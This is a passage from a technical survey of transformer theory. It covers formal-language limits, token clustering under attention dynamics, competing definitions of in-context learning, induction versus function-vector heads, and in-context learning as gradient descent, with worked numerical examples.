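More seriously, the proof doesn't explain the failures. It relies on attention weights vanishing once a string exceeds the attention span, but Li and Cotterell point out that their test strings were never that long. With 32-bit numbers and at most 500 symbols, the weights were all far above zero, and the proof doesn't rule out a transformer that counts a's and b's at those lengths. They regard this as a strength, because the networks showed no extra ability even under favourable conditions. But it also means that the networks must have failed for some reason other than the mechanism in the proof, most likely training, as with parity.

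The experiments by Altabaa and colleagues show that training sometimes gets past this boundary. Li and Cotterell's theorem excludes nested brackets of unlimited depth, because no finite automaton can recognise them. Yet one small softmax transformer without a positional encoding, trained on inputs of at most 32 pairs of brackets, passed at every tested size up to 256 pairs. Its input began with a special token, and the pass mark was 90%, not a perfect score. It was also the only one of five runs in its configuration to succeed. Its success fits the prediction from C-RASP that a solution exists, because two running counts, one of opening brackets and one of closing brackets, are enough.

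## Attention as a system of moving particles

The theorems about what transformers can compute fix the number of layers and let the input grow, while another group does the reverse. This second group concerns the claim that token representations, the vectors a model computes at each position, become alike as they pass through many layers. Researchers call this oversmoothing, token uniformity or rank collapse, and usually regard it as a fault because a network with identical vectors can no longer distinguish between words.

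In *A mathematical perspective on Transformers*, Geshkovski, Letrouit and colleagues (2023) tested whether tokens come to point in similar directions in ALBERT XLarge v2, a trained language model with 24 layers. They ran one Wikipedia paragraph through the model and compared the directions of every pair of tokens at several layers. The share of pairs pointing in nearly the same direction grew in later layers, and grew further when they ran the model to 48 layers. ALBERT can run past its normal depth because it uses the same weights in every layer. Most language models use different weights in each layer, so a result from one paragraph in ALBERT is weak evidence about them.

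### Tokens as points on a sphere

To explain the effect, Geshkovski and colleagues treat each token as a point on a sphere and depth as time. Each point moves towards a weighted average of all the points, itself included:

$$\dot x_i = P_{x_i}\Big(\sum_j \alpha_{ij}\,x_j\Big)$$

The $\alpha_{ij}$ are softmax attention weights, with the query, key and value matrices all set to the identity. The score of a pair is $\beta\, x_i\cdot x_j$, so a token attends most to tokens that resemble it, and $\beta$ controls how strong this preference is. The projection $P_{x_i}$ removes the part of the average that points along $x_i$, which keeps the token on the sphere. The sphere stands in for the normalisation that real networks use to control the length of vectors.

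One layer with two tokens is easy to work out. Let the tokens be the perpendicular vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1), and let $\beta=1$. Token (1, 0) has a score of 1 with itself and 0 with the other, so its attention weights are $e/(e+1)=0.731$ and 0.269, and its average is (0.731, 0.269). A real layer adds this average to the vector already there, which engineers call a residual connection. The result is (1.731, 0.269), and by symmetry the other token becomes (0.269, 1.731). The cosine between them, which was 0, is now

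$$\frac{2\times 1.731\times 0.269}{1.731^2+0.269^2}\approx 0.30 .$$

If we rescale both vectors to length 1 and repeat the step three more times, the cosine rises to 0.62, 0.84 and 0.95. Without the residual connection, the first layer alone would have raised it to 0.65. Dong and colleagues proved in 2021 that networks made only of attention layers lose rank (the number of independent directions their vectors span) doubly exponentially with depth.

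### The clustering theorem

Rigollet (2026), in *The Mean-Field Dynamics of Transformers*, sets out the main theorem, which grew out of earlier work on synchronisation: as time goes to infinity, all the tokens converge to a single point. It holds for every $\beta\ge 0$, under these assumptions:

- There are finitely many tokens, in at least three dimensions. (A later proof covers the circle.)
- Every layer has the same weights, and the query, key and value matrices are the identity.
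- Each layer has one attention head and no feed-forward part (the small network that follows attention).
- Every token attends to every other, including later ones.
- Normalisation keeps all the tokens on the unit sphere.
- Layers are so thin that depth becomes continuous, and there is no limit to the depth.
- The starting positions avoid an exceptional set of zero volume.

The proof uses an energy, $\frac{1}{2\beta}\sum_{i,j}e^{\beta x_i\cdot x_j}$, which never falls as the tokens move and is largest when they all coincide. The tokens must therefore approach some resting state. In some resting states the tokens don't all coincide. For example, two tokens at exactly opposite poles don't move, because their average lies along the line through both. But all such states are unstable, and almost no starting position leads to one.

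Letting the number of tokens go to infinity, known as the mean-field limit, changes the answer. In *Quantitative Clustering in Mean-Field Transformer Models*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025) proved exponentially fast collapse in this limit only for small $\beta$. For $\beta$ of 100 or more, they found a resting state that isn't a single cluster.

### Clusters that last

The theorem gives no time by which the tokens must come together. If $\beta$ is 10 instead of 1 in the two-token example, each token gives the other a weight of 0.000045, and one layer raises the cosine between them from 0 to about 0.000045. The tokens would then need more than 2,000 layers to come together.

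Geshkovski, Koubbi and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic metastability in the self-attention model*, proved a general version of this. Suppose the $n$ tokens start in a few tight groups. Let $\varepsilon$ measure the width of the groups, and let $\alpha$ be roughly the largest cosine between tokens in different groups. Each group contracts almost to a point, and the groups then stay apart until at least time

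$$\frac{\varepsilon}{n}\,e^{(1-\alpha)\beta},$$

which grows exponentially with $\beta$. In their simulation of five tokens on a circle with $\beta=4$, two clusters had formed by about time 9 and lasted until about time 356.

This simulation illustrates the theorem but falls outside it. The theorem requires

$$1-\alpha-8\varepsilon-\tfrac{1}{\beta}\ln\tfrac{2n^2}{\varepsilon}>0 .$$

With five tokens and $\beta=4$, the left side is negative even when the groups are at opposite poles and $\varepsilon$ has its most favourable value, 1/32. The clusters therefore last in cases the proof doesn't cover. The paper also notes that random starting positions on the circle rarely satisfy the condition when there are many tokens, although simulations still show long-lived clusters.

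So the informal claim has two formal versions with different consequences for a real network. With unlimited depth, all tokens merge, but at the depth of a real network they may form several groups that hardly move. Citing the infinite-time theorem as a description of 24 layers therefore changes the claim.

The 2023 paper acknowledges this problem. It describes the single-point limit as "at odds with practical observations", because it interprets the final spread of tokens as the spread of possible next words, and a single point would leave only one. This interpretation doesn't match how a language model makes predictions. The model predicts the next token from the vector at one position, and that single vector can give every token in the vocabulary a probability. Collapse to a single point would not force the model to be certain, but it would do harm by erasing the differences between contexts.

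### Normalisation and long inputs

The model has helped to explain two engineering choices, the first of which is where to normalise. The equations above rescale each token after attention updates it. GPT and LLaMA instead normalise only the copy of each token's vector that goes into attention, then add attention's output to the original vector, which can keep growing.

Rigollet compares the two arrangements in a simpler version of the model, in which every pair of tokens has the same cosine $\rho$. Near the end of the collapse, normalising afterwards gives $\dot\delta=-2\delta$, where $\delta=1-\rho$ is the remaining difference, so the difference shrinks like $e^{-2t}$. If the original vector can grow, each unit of time adds about one unit to its length. The same addition turns a long vector less than a short one, so the equation becomes $\dot\delta\approx-2\delta/t$ and the difference shrinks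 only like $1/t^2$. Leaving constants aside, at $t=10$ these are about $2\times10^{-9}$ and $0.01$. Engineers already believed that the GPT arrangement made better use of depth, and the model gives a reason for this. Simulations of a transformer with random weights also support the comparison.

The other choice concerns long inputs. If 1,000 tokens are mutually perpendicular and $\beta=1$, each token's attention weight is 0.0027 on itself and 0.0010 on each of the others. All the tokens therefore receive nearly the same average, and the cosine between any two attention outputs is 0.997 after a single layer. Increasing $\beta$ with the length of the text can prevent this.

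Rigollet sets $\beta=\gamma\ln n$ and reports a theorem with a sharp threshold at $\gamma=1/(1-\rho)$. If every pair of tokens starts with a cosine of $\rho=0.5$, the threshold is $\gamma=2$. As $n$ grows, the cosine between attention outputs tends to 1 below the threshold, because every token averages over nearly all the others. Above the threshold it stays at 0.5, because each token attends almost only to itself. Exactly at the threshold it tends to 0.8, and tokens still exchange information without becoming identical. Qwen and several other long-context systems scale attention with the logarithm of the length. The theorem explains why the scale should grow logarithmically, but it assumes equal angles between all tokens, so it can't determine the best $\gamma$ for real text.

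### Other value matrices

Geshkovski and colleagues called their 2023 model a toy and listed what it leaves out, including multiple heads and feed-forward layers. They also used ALBERT to check the simplification that tokens move on a sphere. ALBERT's normalisation multiplies each coordinate by a learned number, which could stretch the sphere into an ellipsoid, but these numbers were nearly equal, with an average of 0.44 and a standard deviation of 0.008. The use of identity matrices had less support. Simulations with random matrices looked similar, but later work found that the choice of matrices can change where the tokens end up.

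Before training, engineers usually give each layer a different random value matrix. Fedorov, Sander and colleagues (2026), in *Clustering in Deep Stochastic Transformers*, a paper from January, studied an attention-only network of this kind as the number of layers goes to infinity. They proved that two tokens end either at the same point or at opposite poles. With identity queries and keys, opposite poles have a positive probability exactly when

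$$d-2<\cosh(2\beta),$$

where $d$ is the number of dimensions. In four dimensions this requires $\beta$ above about 0.66, and in 512 dimensions above about 3.5. The theorem covers only two tokens. For larger numbers, the evidence is a set of simulations in which opposite pairs also appeared and persisted.

Whether randomness has prevented collapse depends on how collapse is measured. Two opposite vectors have a cosine similarity of −1, so they haven't become alike. But they lie on one line, so their rank has still fallen to one. The result contradicts the claim that tokens end up pointing the same way, but not the claim that they lose rank.

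Fedorov and colleagues also trained a 128-layer image classifier made only of attention. It was more accurate when its value matrices started random than when they all started as the identity. The experiment used trained networks, but it measured accuracy on small images, not clustering in language.

Models that generate text use causal attention, which excludes later tokens. In *Clustering in Causal Attention Masking*, Karagodin, Polyanskiy and Rigollet (2024) proved that all tokens still merge if the value matrix is the identity, whatever the queries and keys. In a simulation, 200 tokens formed seven clusters by time 150, and the clusters barely moved until at least time 500. *Two-Clustering Regime of Token Dynamics in Causal Attention* (2026) analyses attention that changes over time, another possible source of long-lived clusters.

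If the value matrix instead stretches every direction by a different positive amount, the first token in the text turns towards the direction of greatest stretch, or its opposite. Karagodin and colleagues conjectured that almost always the other tokens end at one of these two poles as well. In November 2026, Yi, in *Attention Can Hold Tokens Apart* (2026), disproved this with a two-token example. The value matrix multiplies the horizontal coordinate by 8 and the vertical one by 3. The first token settles at (1, 0), and the other can settle at (−0.8, 0.6), where it gives the first token a weight of 1/3 and itself 2/3. Its weighted average is then

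$$\tfrac13(8,\,0)+\tfrac23(-6.4,\,1.8)=(-1.6,\,1.2)=2\times(-0.8,\,0.6).$$

The average points exactly along the token's own direction, so the token stays where it is. Yi proved that this position is stable, so the tokens return to it after a small disturbance. The same holds for a layer-by-layer update with a residual connection and steps of any size, so the result doesn't depend on treating depth as continuous. About 38% of 20,000 simulated random starts ended away from the two poles. Yi also proved that three clusters can remain stable at least 90° apart, although only 2% of simulated starts reached the arrangement in the proof.

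If the value matrix instead has its greatest stretch in two or more directions at once, every resting state except full agreement is unstable. This includes the identity matrix, which stretches all directions equally. Using the identity to simplify the causal model therefore removes the stable states in which attention could keep tokens apart. Yi adds that the results do not predict how many clusters a given language model forms.

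The energy argument also depends on symmetry. It applies when the query–key product is symmetric and suitably matched to the value matrix, and ordinary training imposes no such condition. Mireles James (2026), in *From Low-Dimensional Chaos to High-Dimensional Dynamics in Self-Attention Systems*, dropped the condition for three tokens on an ellipse and proved that they can circulate forever. With the value matrix

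$$\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\1&1\end{pmatrix}$$

on the unit circle, for example, three tokens that start close together approach one another while their common direction keeps rotating. They become alike without ever settling at a point. For other matrices, simulations gave strong evidence of chaos, where tiny differences in the starting positions grow exponentially, but Mireles James did not prove it.

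### Feed-forward layers and training

Rigollet wrote in February 2026 that feed-forward layers could be added "without altering the core behavior", but whether that holds depends on what training does with them. *Training-Induced Escape from Token Clustering in a Mean-Field Formulation of Transformers* (Isobe, Inoue and Imaizumi, May 2026) studies a model with infinitely many tokens and a little random noise. It fixes the attention matrices and trains only a simplified feed-forward part, with a penalty on large parameters.

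They proved two results. If the tokens start out clustered and the feed-forward parameters start at zero, a single small step of training can already drive the tokens out of the cluster near the last layers, provided the move reduces the training loss. For the best possible parameters in a network of large depth $T$, the distance from the clustered state, measured by energy, is at most

$$C\big(e^{-at}+e^{-a(T-t)}\big)$$

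at depth $t$, for some positive constants $C$ and $a$. This is tiny in the middle of the network and larger at both ends. The penalty accounts for the pattern: it's cheapest to let attention cluster the tokens and use the feed-forward part only near the end, where it affects the output. However, the formula is an upper bound, so it permits a late escape without requiring one. It also assumes that the tokens start with some bias towards a cluster.

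Simulations with 64 tokens showed the whole sequence, from clustering through a long plateau to a late escape. Isobe and colleagues point to similar patterns in trained language models. Other researchers have removed many of these models' middle layers with little damage and found sharp changes in the representations near the end. Isobe and colleagues don't claim that their model explains these findings, and they made no measurements of their own on pretrained transformers.

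### Tests on trained language models

In *Dynamical Properties of Tokens in Self-Attention and Effects of Positional Encoding*, Pham and colleagues (2025) tested trained language models using a theory without normalisation, so vectors can change length. "Convergence" in this theory means that the vectors shrink to zero, not that they point the same way. Pham and colleagues proved that this happens under some conditions on the weights, and that the vectors grow without limit under others.

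They trained a 24-layer language model on Wikipedia text while forcing its matrices to meet one set of conditions or the other. They then measured versions without normalisation or feed-forward layers, to match the theory. The vectors shrank or grew as predicted, and they also grew in GPT-2 after the same parts were removed. These tests support the theory's account of attention, but they don't describe GPT-2 as people use it, because the removed parts control and change the vectors.

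The complete 24-layer model gave the more informative result for the original claim. In its later layers, the tokens still moved in several groups, each with its own direction, which resembles the long-lived clusters more than the single point of the infinite-depth theorem.

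## Two measurements called in-context learning

Whether two opposite vectors count as collapsed depends on whether we measure cosine similarity or rank. Similarly, researchers use the name in-context learning (ICL) for two different measurements. One is the share of questions a model answers correctly when its prompt contains worked examples. The other is how much better the model predicts late tokens in a text than early ones. Many researchers took results about the second as an explanation of the first.

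### Examples in a prompt and positions in a text

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), which introduced OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter language model GPT-3, made the term "in-context learning" widely known. It distinguishes two loops. In the outer loop, training on a huge collection of text adjusts the model's weights. In the inner loop, called in-context learning, the trained model reads a single sequence and adapts to the task in it, or recognises that task, while its weights stay the same.

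"Language Models are Few-Shot Learners" tested in-context learning mainly with few-shot prompts, which contain solved examples, typically 10 to 100, followed by an unsolved one. A short version is "cold → hot, up → down, early →", which the model should continue with "late". On TriviaQA, a set of quiz questions, GPT-3 answered 64.3% correctly with no examples, 68.0% with one and 71.2% with many. The many examples added 6.9 percentage points to the 64.3% that the model could already achieve without them. Few-shot accuracy measures the total, although the informal claim is about the improvement.

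Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, a paper from Anthropic, pointed out that two conceptions of ICL already existed and chose the other one. They compared a model's average loss at the 50th and 500th tokens of ordinary texts. The loss at a token is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave it. With the sign that later researchers prefer, the score is

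$$\bar\ell_{50}-\bar\ell_{500},$$

where $\bar\ell_j$ is the average loss at position $j$. It is now often called the token-loss difference. Olsson and colleagues liked that it doesn't depend on a choice of tasks, but conceded that it doesn't isolate any specific behaviour.

Suppose a model has a loss of 3.0 at the 50th token and 2.5 at the 500th. Its score is the difference, 0.5. A better model with losses of 2.4 and 2.1 scores 0.3. The typical probability given to the correct token rises from about 5% to 8% in the first model and from about 9% to 12% in the second. The second model predicts the 50th token better than the first predicts the 500th, but it gets the lower score because it improves less between the two positions.

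Something close to this happens in real models. Olsson and colleagues found a score of about 0.4 in models ranging from a tiny two-layer transformer to one with 13 billion parameters. The large models predicted better at every position, but they gained most of their advantage within the first ten tokens. In the GPT-3 experiments, by contrast, few-shot accuracy rose steeply with model size. Treating the two measures as the same would therefore imply that the 13-billion-parameter model is no better at learning from its prompt than the tiny one.

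### Induction heads

Olsson and colleagues proposed that most in-context learning comes from induction heads, which look up what followed the current token earlier in the text. One of their examples is the first paragraph of *Harry Potter*, in which "Mrs Dursley" appears several times. The mechanism takes two steps:

1. In one layer, a head copies information about each token into the position after it. The position of "Dursley" now also contains the information that "Mrs" came before.
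2. In a later layer, when the model reaches another "Mrs", the induction head's query matches positions that follow an earlier "Mrs". The head attends to "Dursley" and makes it more probable as the next token.

This works for any pair of tokens, so researchers can look for induction heads with random text. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, used sequences of 50 random tokens $r_1,\dots,r_{50}$ followed by a copy $r'_1,\dots,r'_{50}$. A head's induction score adds up how strongly each token in the copy attends to the token that followed its first occurrence:

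$$S_I=\sum_i \alpha(r'_i,\,r_{i+1}).$$

Here $\alpha(x,y)$ is the head's attention weight from $x$ to $y$. They averaged this sum over 1,000 sequences and scaled it to lie between 0 and 1.

Olsson and colleagues had several kinds of evidence for their proposal. In models with more than one layer, the token-loss difference jumped from below 0.15 to about 0.4 early in training, and induction heads formed in the same period. One-layer models showed no jump, because the mechanism needs two layers. When they changed the architecture so that a key could include information about the preceding token, the jump appeared in one-layer models too. In small attention-only models, removing the induction heads eliminated almost all of the token-loss difference. For large models, their evidence was mainly correlational, as they stated clearly.

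The jump also made some predictions worse. In the *Harry Potter* paragraph, the models became better at predicting repeated names but worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" until then.

### Function-vector heads

In 2023 and 2024, two other teams, Hendel and colleagues and Todd and colleagues, found a different mechanism. Some heads produce a vector that represents the task itself, such as "give the opposite". Yin and Steinhardt used the method of Todd and colleagues to identify these function-vector (FV) heads:

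1. Run the model on many correct prompts for a task $t$ and average the head's output. Call the average $\bar a^t$.
2. Shuffle the answers in the examples, giving prompts such as "cold → down, up → hot, early →". The examples no longer show the task.
3. Run the model on a shuffled prompt $\tilde p$, replace the head's output with $\bar a^t$, and record how much the probability of the correct answer $y$ rises.

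The FV score is this rise:

$$S_{FV}(a\mid\tilde p)=f(\tilde p\mid a:=\bar a^t)[y]-f(\tilde p)[y].$$

Here $f(\cdot)[y]$ is the probability the model gives to $y$. If "late" has probability 0.10 after the shuffled examples and 0.25 after the replacement, the head scores 0.15 on that prompt. Yin and Steinhardt averaged the score over many tasks, with 100 prompts per task and ten examples per prompt.

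The function vector is the sum of the average outputs of the highest-scoring heads. When Yin and Steinhardt added it to each model's internal vectors a third of the way through the layers, most models recovered most of the accuracy they had lost on shuffled prompts.

### Removing each kind of head

Yin and Steinhardt compared the two kinds of head in 12 models: seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, four versions of GPT-2, and Llama 2 with 7 billion. They counted the top 2% of heads by induction score as induction heads, and the top 2% by FV score as FV heads. In seven of the models the two groups had no heads in common, and in the rest the overlap was 5–15%. But the scores were correlated. In most models, a typical head of either kind scored higher on the other measure than 90–95% of all heads.

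To test what each group contributes, they used mean ablation, which replaces the outputs of selected heads with their average outputs. They ablated 1% to 20% of the heads and compared the results with ablating random heads. They used 45 tasks, including translation, antonyms and naming a country's capital. They took 37 of these from Todd and colleagues, using 26 to find the FV heads and keeping 11 for testing. The other eight are new, and four of them test whether a model can keep track of which property belongs to which thing.

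In the first round, ablating FV heads reduced few-shot accuracy more than ablating induction heads did. Ablating induction heads still reduced it more than ablating random heads did. The gap between FV and induction heads shrank as more heads were ablated, but this was hard to interpret because the two sets also overlapped more.

They therefore repeated the test, leaving the top 2% of FV heads intact when ablating induction heads, and vice versa. Pythia 6.9B has 1,024 heads, so this protected about 20. In models with more than a billion parameters, ablating induction heads now did about as much harm as ablating random heads, while ablating FV heads still greatly reduced few-shot accuracy. The gap grew with model size. In the 70-million-parameter model, ablating either kind of head had similar effects.

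The order was reversed for the token-loss difference, measured on 10,000 samples from a large text collection. In models with 345 million parameters or more, ablating induction heads reduced it more than ablating the other kind did, although the gap narrowed as model size increased. In the smallest models, ablating either kind had little more effect than ablating random heads.

The induction score measures where a head attends in random text. The FV score already measures how much a head helps with few-shot prompts, so it is not very surprising that ablating heads with high FV scores hurts few-shot accuracy, even on new tasks. The result for induction heads is more informative because many researchers had expected few-shot learning to depend on them.

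### Why the results seemed to conflict

"Induction heads drive in-context learning" and "FV heads drive in-context learning" seem to conflict mostly because the measure of in-context learning changed. Olsson and colleagues had defined it by loss, but later work cited them for a claim about few-shot prompts. Yin and Steinhardt consider this the main cause and name two others. Earlier ablation studies had attributed to induction heads the effects of heads that acted as both induction and FV heads, and the best causal evidence came from small models, where the two kinds of head differ little.

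Because the token-loss difference subtracts one loss from another, it also stays the same when the model gets worse by an equal amount at both positions. If ablating some heads raises the loss from 3.0 to 3.2 at the 50th token and from 2.5 to 2.7 at the 500th, the score is still 0.5.

In *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (October 2026), Kapl, Maile and colleagues found a similar pattern in models with about three billion parameters. They repeated the ablations with exclusion and measured the loss at every position. The damage from ablating FV heads appeared early in the text and then largely levelled off, while the damage from ablating induction heads kept growing. In their standard model, ablating FV heads did more damage even to late tokens, but ablating induction heads lowered the token-loss difference more. So the heads that matter most to the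 token-loss difference are not necessarily the ones that matter most for predicting late tokens.

The ablations also do not show that induction heads are irrelevant to few-shot learning. In the Pythia models, induction heads appeared after about 1,000 of 143,000 training steps, and few-shot accuracy began to rise at about the same time. FV heads appeared only after about 16,000 steps. Many FV heads had high induction scores earlier in training, but no induction head had started as an FV head. Yin and Steinhardt suggest that induction heads are an early version of FV heads. They also consider that FV heads might combine induction with another mechanism, but this is harder to reconcile with the ablations, because removing FV heads with low induction scores still reduced few-shot accuracy a lot. Removing induction heads during training would be a direct test, since ablating a finished model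 shows only what it depends on at the end.

### A score that fell as models improved

Kapl and colleagues compared three ways of building a 36-layer network. The standard model had all its layers from the start. The grown model began with four and repeatedly duplicated some of them during training. The looped model had 28 distinct layers and ran eight of them twice. All three trained on the same 100 billion tokens.

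They computed the token-loss difference from average losses at positions 40–60 and 490–510. They also tested few-shot performance on 19 tasks with ten examples each, scoring answers by their word overlap with the correct ones. As training went on, few-shot performance rose in all three models while the token-loss difference fell. As in the worked example, the difference fell because predictions of early tokens improved more than those of later ones.

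Kapl and colleagues always gave ten examples in this test, so part of the rise in few-shot performance may also come from knowledge the models gained in training, rather than from better learning from examples.

At the end of training, both unusual models had higher token-loss differences than the standard one, and Kapl and colleagues conclude that they "benefit more from context". The grown model also made better predictions from about the 1,000th token onwards, and was about seven percentage points more accurate on school mathematics problems with eight examples. But the looped model's predictions were worse than the standard model's even at the end of the text. Its score was higher because its early predictions were worse by a larger margin. Kapl and colleagues avoid the wrong conclusion by reporting the losses as well as the differences, and they warn that a change at either position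 can move the score. They trained each model only once, so some of the differences between models could be due to chance.

### How much the term should cover

Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2024), in *The broader spectrum of in-context learning*, want the term to cover any task in which earlier parts of a sequence help to predict later ones. Formally, they require

$$\mathbb E\big[\mathcal L(\pi^*(o_t,t))\big]>\mathbb E\big[\mathcal L(\pi^*(o_1,\dots,o_t))\big].$$

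The left side is the expected loss of the best predictor given only the current observation $o_t$ and its position $t$, and the right side is the expected loss of the best predictor given the whole sequence so far. (The paper prints the inequality the other way round, but its text makes clear that context should lower the loss.) The paper proposes that training on any such data produces some kind of in-context learning, such as repeating an item from earlier in the sequence, working out what "it" refers to, following instructions or playing a role.

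They argue for the broad definition because these abilities may share mechanisms or interfere with one another, which researchers who study only few-shot examples would miss. Much of the theory, including the accounts of ICL as gradient descent, does focus on few-shot examples. *Nested Learning* (2025) similarly objects that formal work narrowed a general idea to transformers trained to predict the next token, and it returns to a broad definition of ICL as the ability to adapt to and learn from a given context.

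The broad definition is so loose that almost any language model would meet it. *Next-token pretraining implies in-context learning* (2025) argues that loss that falls as the context grows necessarily results from training on a mixture of sources, and uses biased coins as an example. Suppose half the training sequences come from a coin that lands heads 90% of the time and half from one that lands heads 10% of the time. A perfectly trained model has an average loss of 0.69 on the first toss and 0.47 on the second, because the first toss suggests which coin it is. This drop counts as in-context learning under the broad definition. When the model is tested on a fair coin, its loss rises to 0.96 on the second toss, because the first one is misleading.

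The definition excludes some cases, such as a sequence of fair coin tosses. But under it, "this language model learns in context" means little more than "this language model uses context".

*The Prompt Report* (2024), a survey of prompting techniques, reports that practitioners often use the term more narrowly, for cases where a model seems to learn a new task from its prompt. Brown and colleagues had deliberately avoided this restriction because they wanted their terms to "remain agnostic" about whether the model learns a task from scratch or recognises a pattern from training.

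The right choice of sense depends on the purpose, as Carnap said of explication. Lampinen and colleagues have a good case for a broad research programme, but someone who wants to know whether examples will help a model with a new task needs the narrow sense. A paper using either sense should also name the quantity it measured, as Yin and Steinhardt do when they replace "ICL score" with "token-loss difference".

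### Whether it is learning

Wies, Levine and Shashua (2023), in *The Learnability of In-Context Learning*, assumed that the training data is a mixture of hidden tasks and proved that a model can efficiently pick up one of these tasks from examples in its prompt. They concluded that, in this setting, ICL is more about identifying a task than learning it. The Bayesian accounts of ICL develop the same idea. Experiments suggest that identifying a task differs from recalling memorised text. *Illusion or Algorithm?* (2025) tested Pythia models on pattern tasks that require no prior knowledge and found abilities that go beyond memorisation. It also cautions that these abilities do not make ICL a general algorithm that works for any task and tokens.

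The most direct treatment is by de Wynter (2025), in *Is In-Context Learning Learning?*, whose answer is yes in theory but only weakly in practice. The theoretical part adapts probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, a standard framework from 1984. A learner $f$ has learned a task if, for test data $E$ from any distribution,

$$\Pr[\text{error}(f,E)\le\epsilon]\ge 1-\delta,$$

with $\epsilon$ and $\delta$ below one half. The framework doesn't restrict how the learner works, so a language model with examples in its prompt qualifies as a learner. This only establishes that the definition can be applied to ICL. Whether a model meets it is a matter for experiment.

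De Wynter tested GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Mixtral and Phi-3.5 on nine tasks, with up to 100 examples and 1.89 million predictions per model. The tasks used artificial strings to limit how much prior knowledge could help. With the best prompts, average accuracy was 94% for finding a fixed pattern in a string, 80% for parity and 63% for checking a path through a maze. The maximum was 95%, because 5% of the labels were deliberately wrong. Accuracy usually peaked at 50 to 100 examples, far more than "few-shot" suggests. With that many examples, replacing the instructions with random words made little difference.

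Accuracy fell when the test inputs came from a different distribution than the examples, especially when the prompt asked the model to reason step by step. De Wynter concludes that in-context learning is a form of learning but not a robust one. The study used models from 2023 and 2024 and left out reasoning models, which de Wynter expected to do better.

The conclusion also depends on a change to the definition of PAC learning. The standard definition tests the learner on the same distribution that supplied its examples, while De Wynter's version also requires success on every other distribution. This is much stricter, although De Wynter describes the two as equivalent. De Wynter also trained conventional methods such as decision trees on five of the tasks, and they too lost accuracy when the distribution changed, on every task except parity. They would not count as robust learners by this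 standard either, so the drop in accuracy is no reason to treat in-context learning as a lesser kind of learning than theirs.

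## In-context learning as gradient descent

De Wynter's test for learning concerns whether a model answers correctly after seeing examples, not how it arrives at the answers. One well-known proposal about the mechanism of in-context learning (here, the few-shot kind) is that the language model trains a much smaller model on the examples in its prompt. It would do this by gradient descent, the method also used to train the language model itself. In *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022) supported this proposal by choosing weights for an attention layer that make it perform exactly one step of gradient descent.

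### One step of gradient descent

Gradient descent reduces a model's loss by repeatedly changing its parameters a little in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. The simple model $y=wx$ has a single weight, $w$. Suppose a prompt gives the examples (1, 2) and (2, 4) and asks for $y$ when $x=3$. Both examples lie on the line $y=2x$, so the right answer is 6.

For $N$ examples, the loss is half the average squared error, and its slope (the gradient) follows from it:

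$$L(w)=\frac{1}{2N}\sum_i (wx_i-y_i)^2,\qquad L'(w)=\frac1N\sum_i (wx_i-y_i)\,x_i .$$

At a starting weight of 0, the slope of the loss is $\tfrac12(-2\times1-4\times2)=-5$. The loss falls as $w$ rises, so gradient descent increases $w$. With a step size of 0.2, the new weight is $0.2\times5=1$, and the prediction for $x=3$ is 3. A second step brings the weight to 1.5 and the prediction to 4.5, and further steps move the prediction towards 6.

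### The same step in an attention layer

If we write out the prediction after one step from zero, without stopping to calculate the new weight, we get

$$\hat y=\frac{\eta}{N}\sum_i (x_i\,x)\,y_i ,$$

where $\eta$ is the step size and $x$ is the new input. This is attention without the softmax, known as linear attention. The query is $x$, the keys are the example inputs, the values are their answers, and the raw scores serve as weights. In the example the scores are 3 and 6, so the output is $0.1\times(3\times2+6\times4)=3.0$, the same as before. The new weight, 1, never appears in the calculation, and the layer's own weights do not change.

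For inputs with many entries and any starting weights $W_0$, von Oswald and colleagues put each input and its answer into one vector $(x_i,y_i)$ and set

$$W_K=W_Q=\begin{pmatrix}I&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix},\quad W_V=\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\W_0&-I\end{pmatrix},\quad P=\frac{\eta}{N}I .$$

The key and query matrices keep the input and replace the answer with zeros. The value matrix computes the current error, $W_0x_i-y_i$, and the output matrix $P$ multiplies the total by the step size divided by $N$. The prediction has the wrong sign, which a final layer can correct.

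The layer also updates the examples, replacing each answer with the error that remains after the step. Here (1, 2) becomes (1, 1) and (2, 4) becomes (2, 2). A second layer of the same kind adds $0.1\times(3\times1+6\times2)=1.5$ to the prediction, giving 4.5, as a second step of gradient descent would. Ding, Levinboim and colleagues (2023) proved in *CausalLM is not optimal for in-context learning* that the match with gradient descent holds for any number of layers. As in the original construction, the new input does not attend to itself, because it comes with no true answer.

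This result concerns expressivity, but von Oswald and colleagues also trained single linear-attention layers on random regression problems. Each problem had its own linear rule, ten examples and ten numbers per input. After a correction for scale, the trained weights matched the constructed ones, and the average of the two sets worked equally well. Deeper networks did better than plain gradient descent and matched a variant that also transforms the inputs at every layer.

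Ahn, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning*, proved that this outcome is the best possible for one layer. When the inputs and rules follow normal distributions, the weights with the lowest training loss carry out one step of preconditioned gradient descent, which uses different step sizes in different directions. Inputs that vary more get smaller steps. If all $d$ inputs are independent with variance 1, every step size is

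$$\frac{n}{n+d+1}$$

for $n$ examples. With ten inputs, this is 0.48 for ten examples and 0.99 for 1,000. A small sample is a less reliable guide to the rule, so the best step is shorter. Zhang and colleagues proved in 2023 that training from a random start reaches such a solution, at least in the idealisation where training moves in infinitely small steps. For linear attention and random regressions, theorists therefore know both that the weights exist and that training finds them.

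### Putting the softmax back

Language models mostly use softmax attention, which changes the example considerably. The softmax turns the scores 3 and 6 into weights of 0.047 and 0.953, and the output is

$$0.047\times2+0.953\times4\approx3.9 .$$

This happens to be closer to 6 than the gradient step was, but no choice of keys and queries can raise the output above 4, because it is an average of 2 and 4 with positive weights. The output matrix could multiply the result by 1.54 to give 6, but the same factor would give 5.8 for $x=2$, where the right answer is 4.

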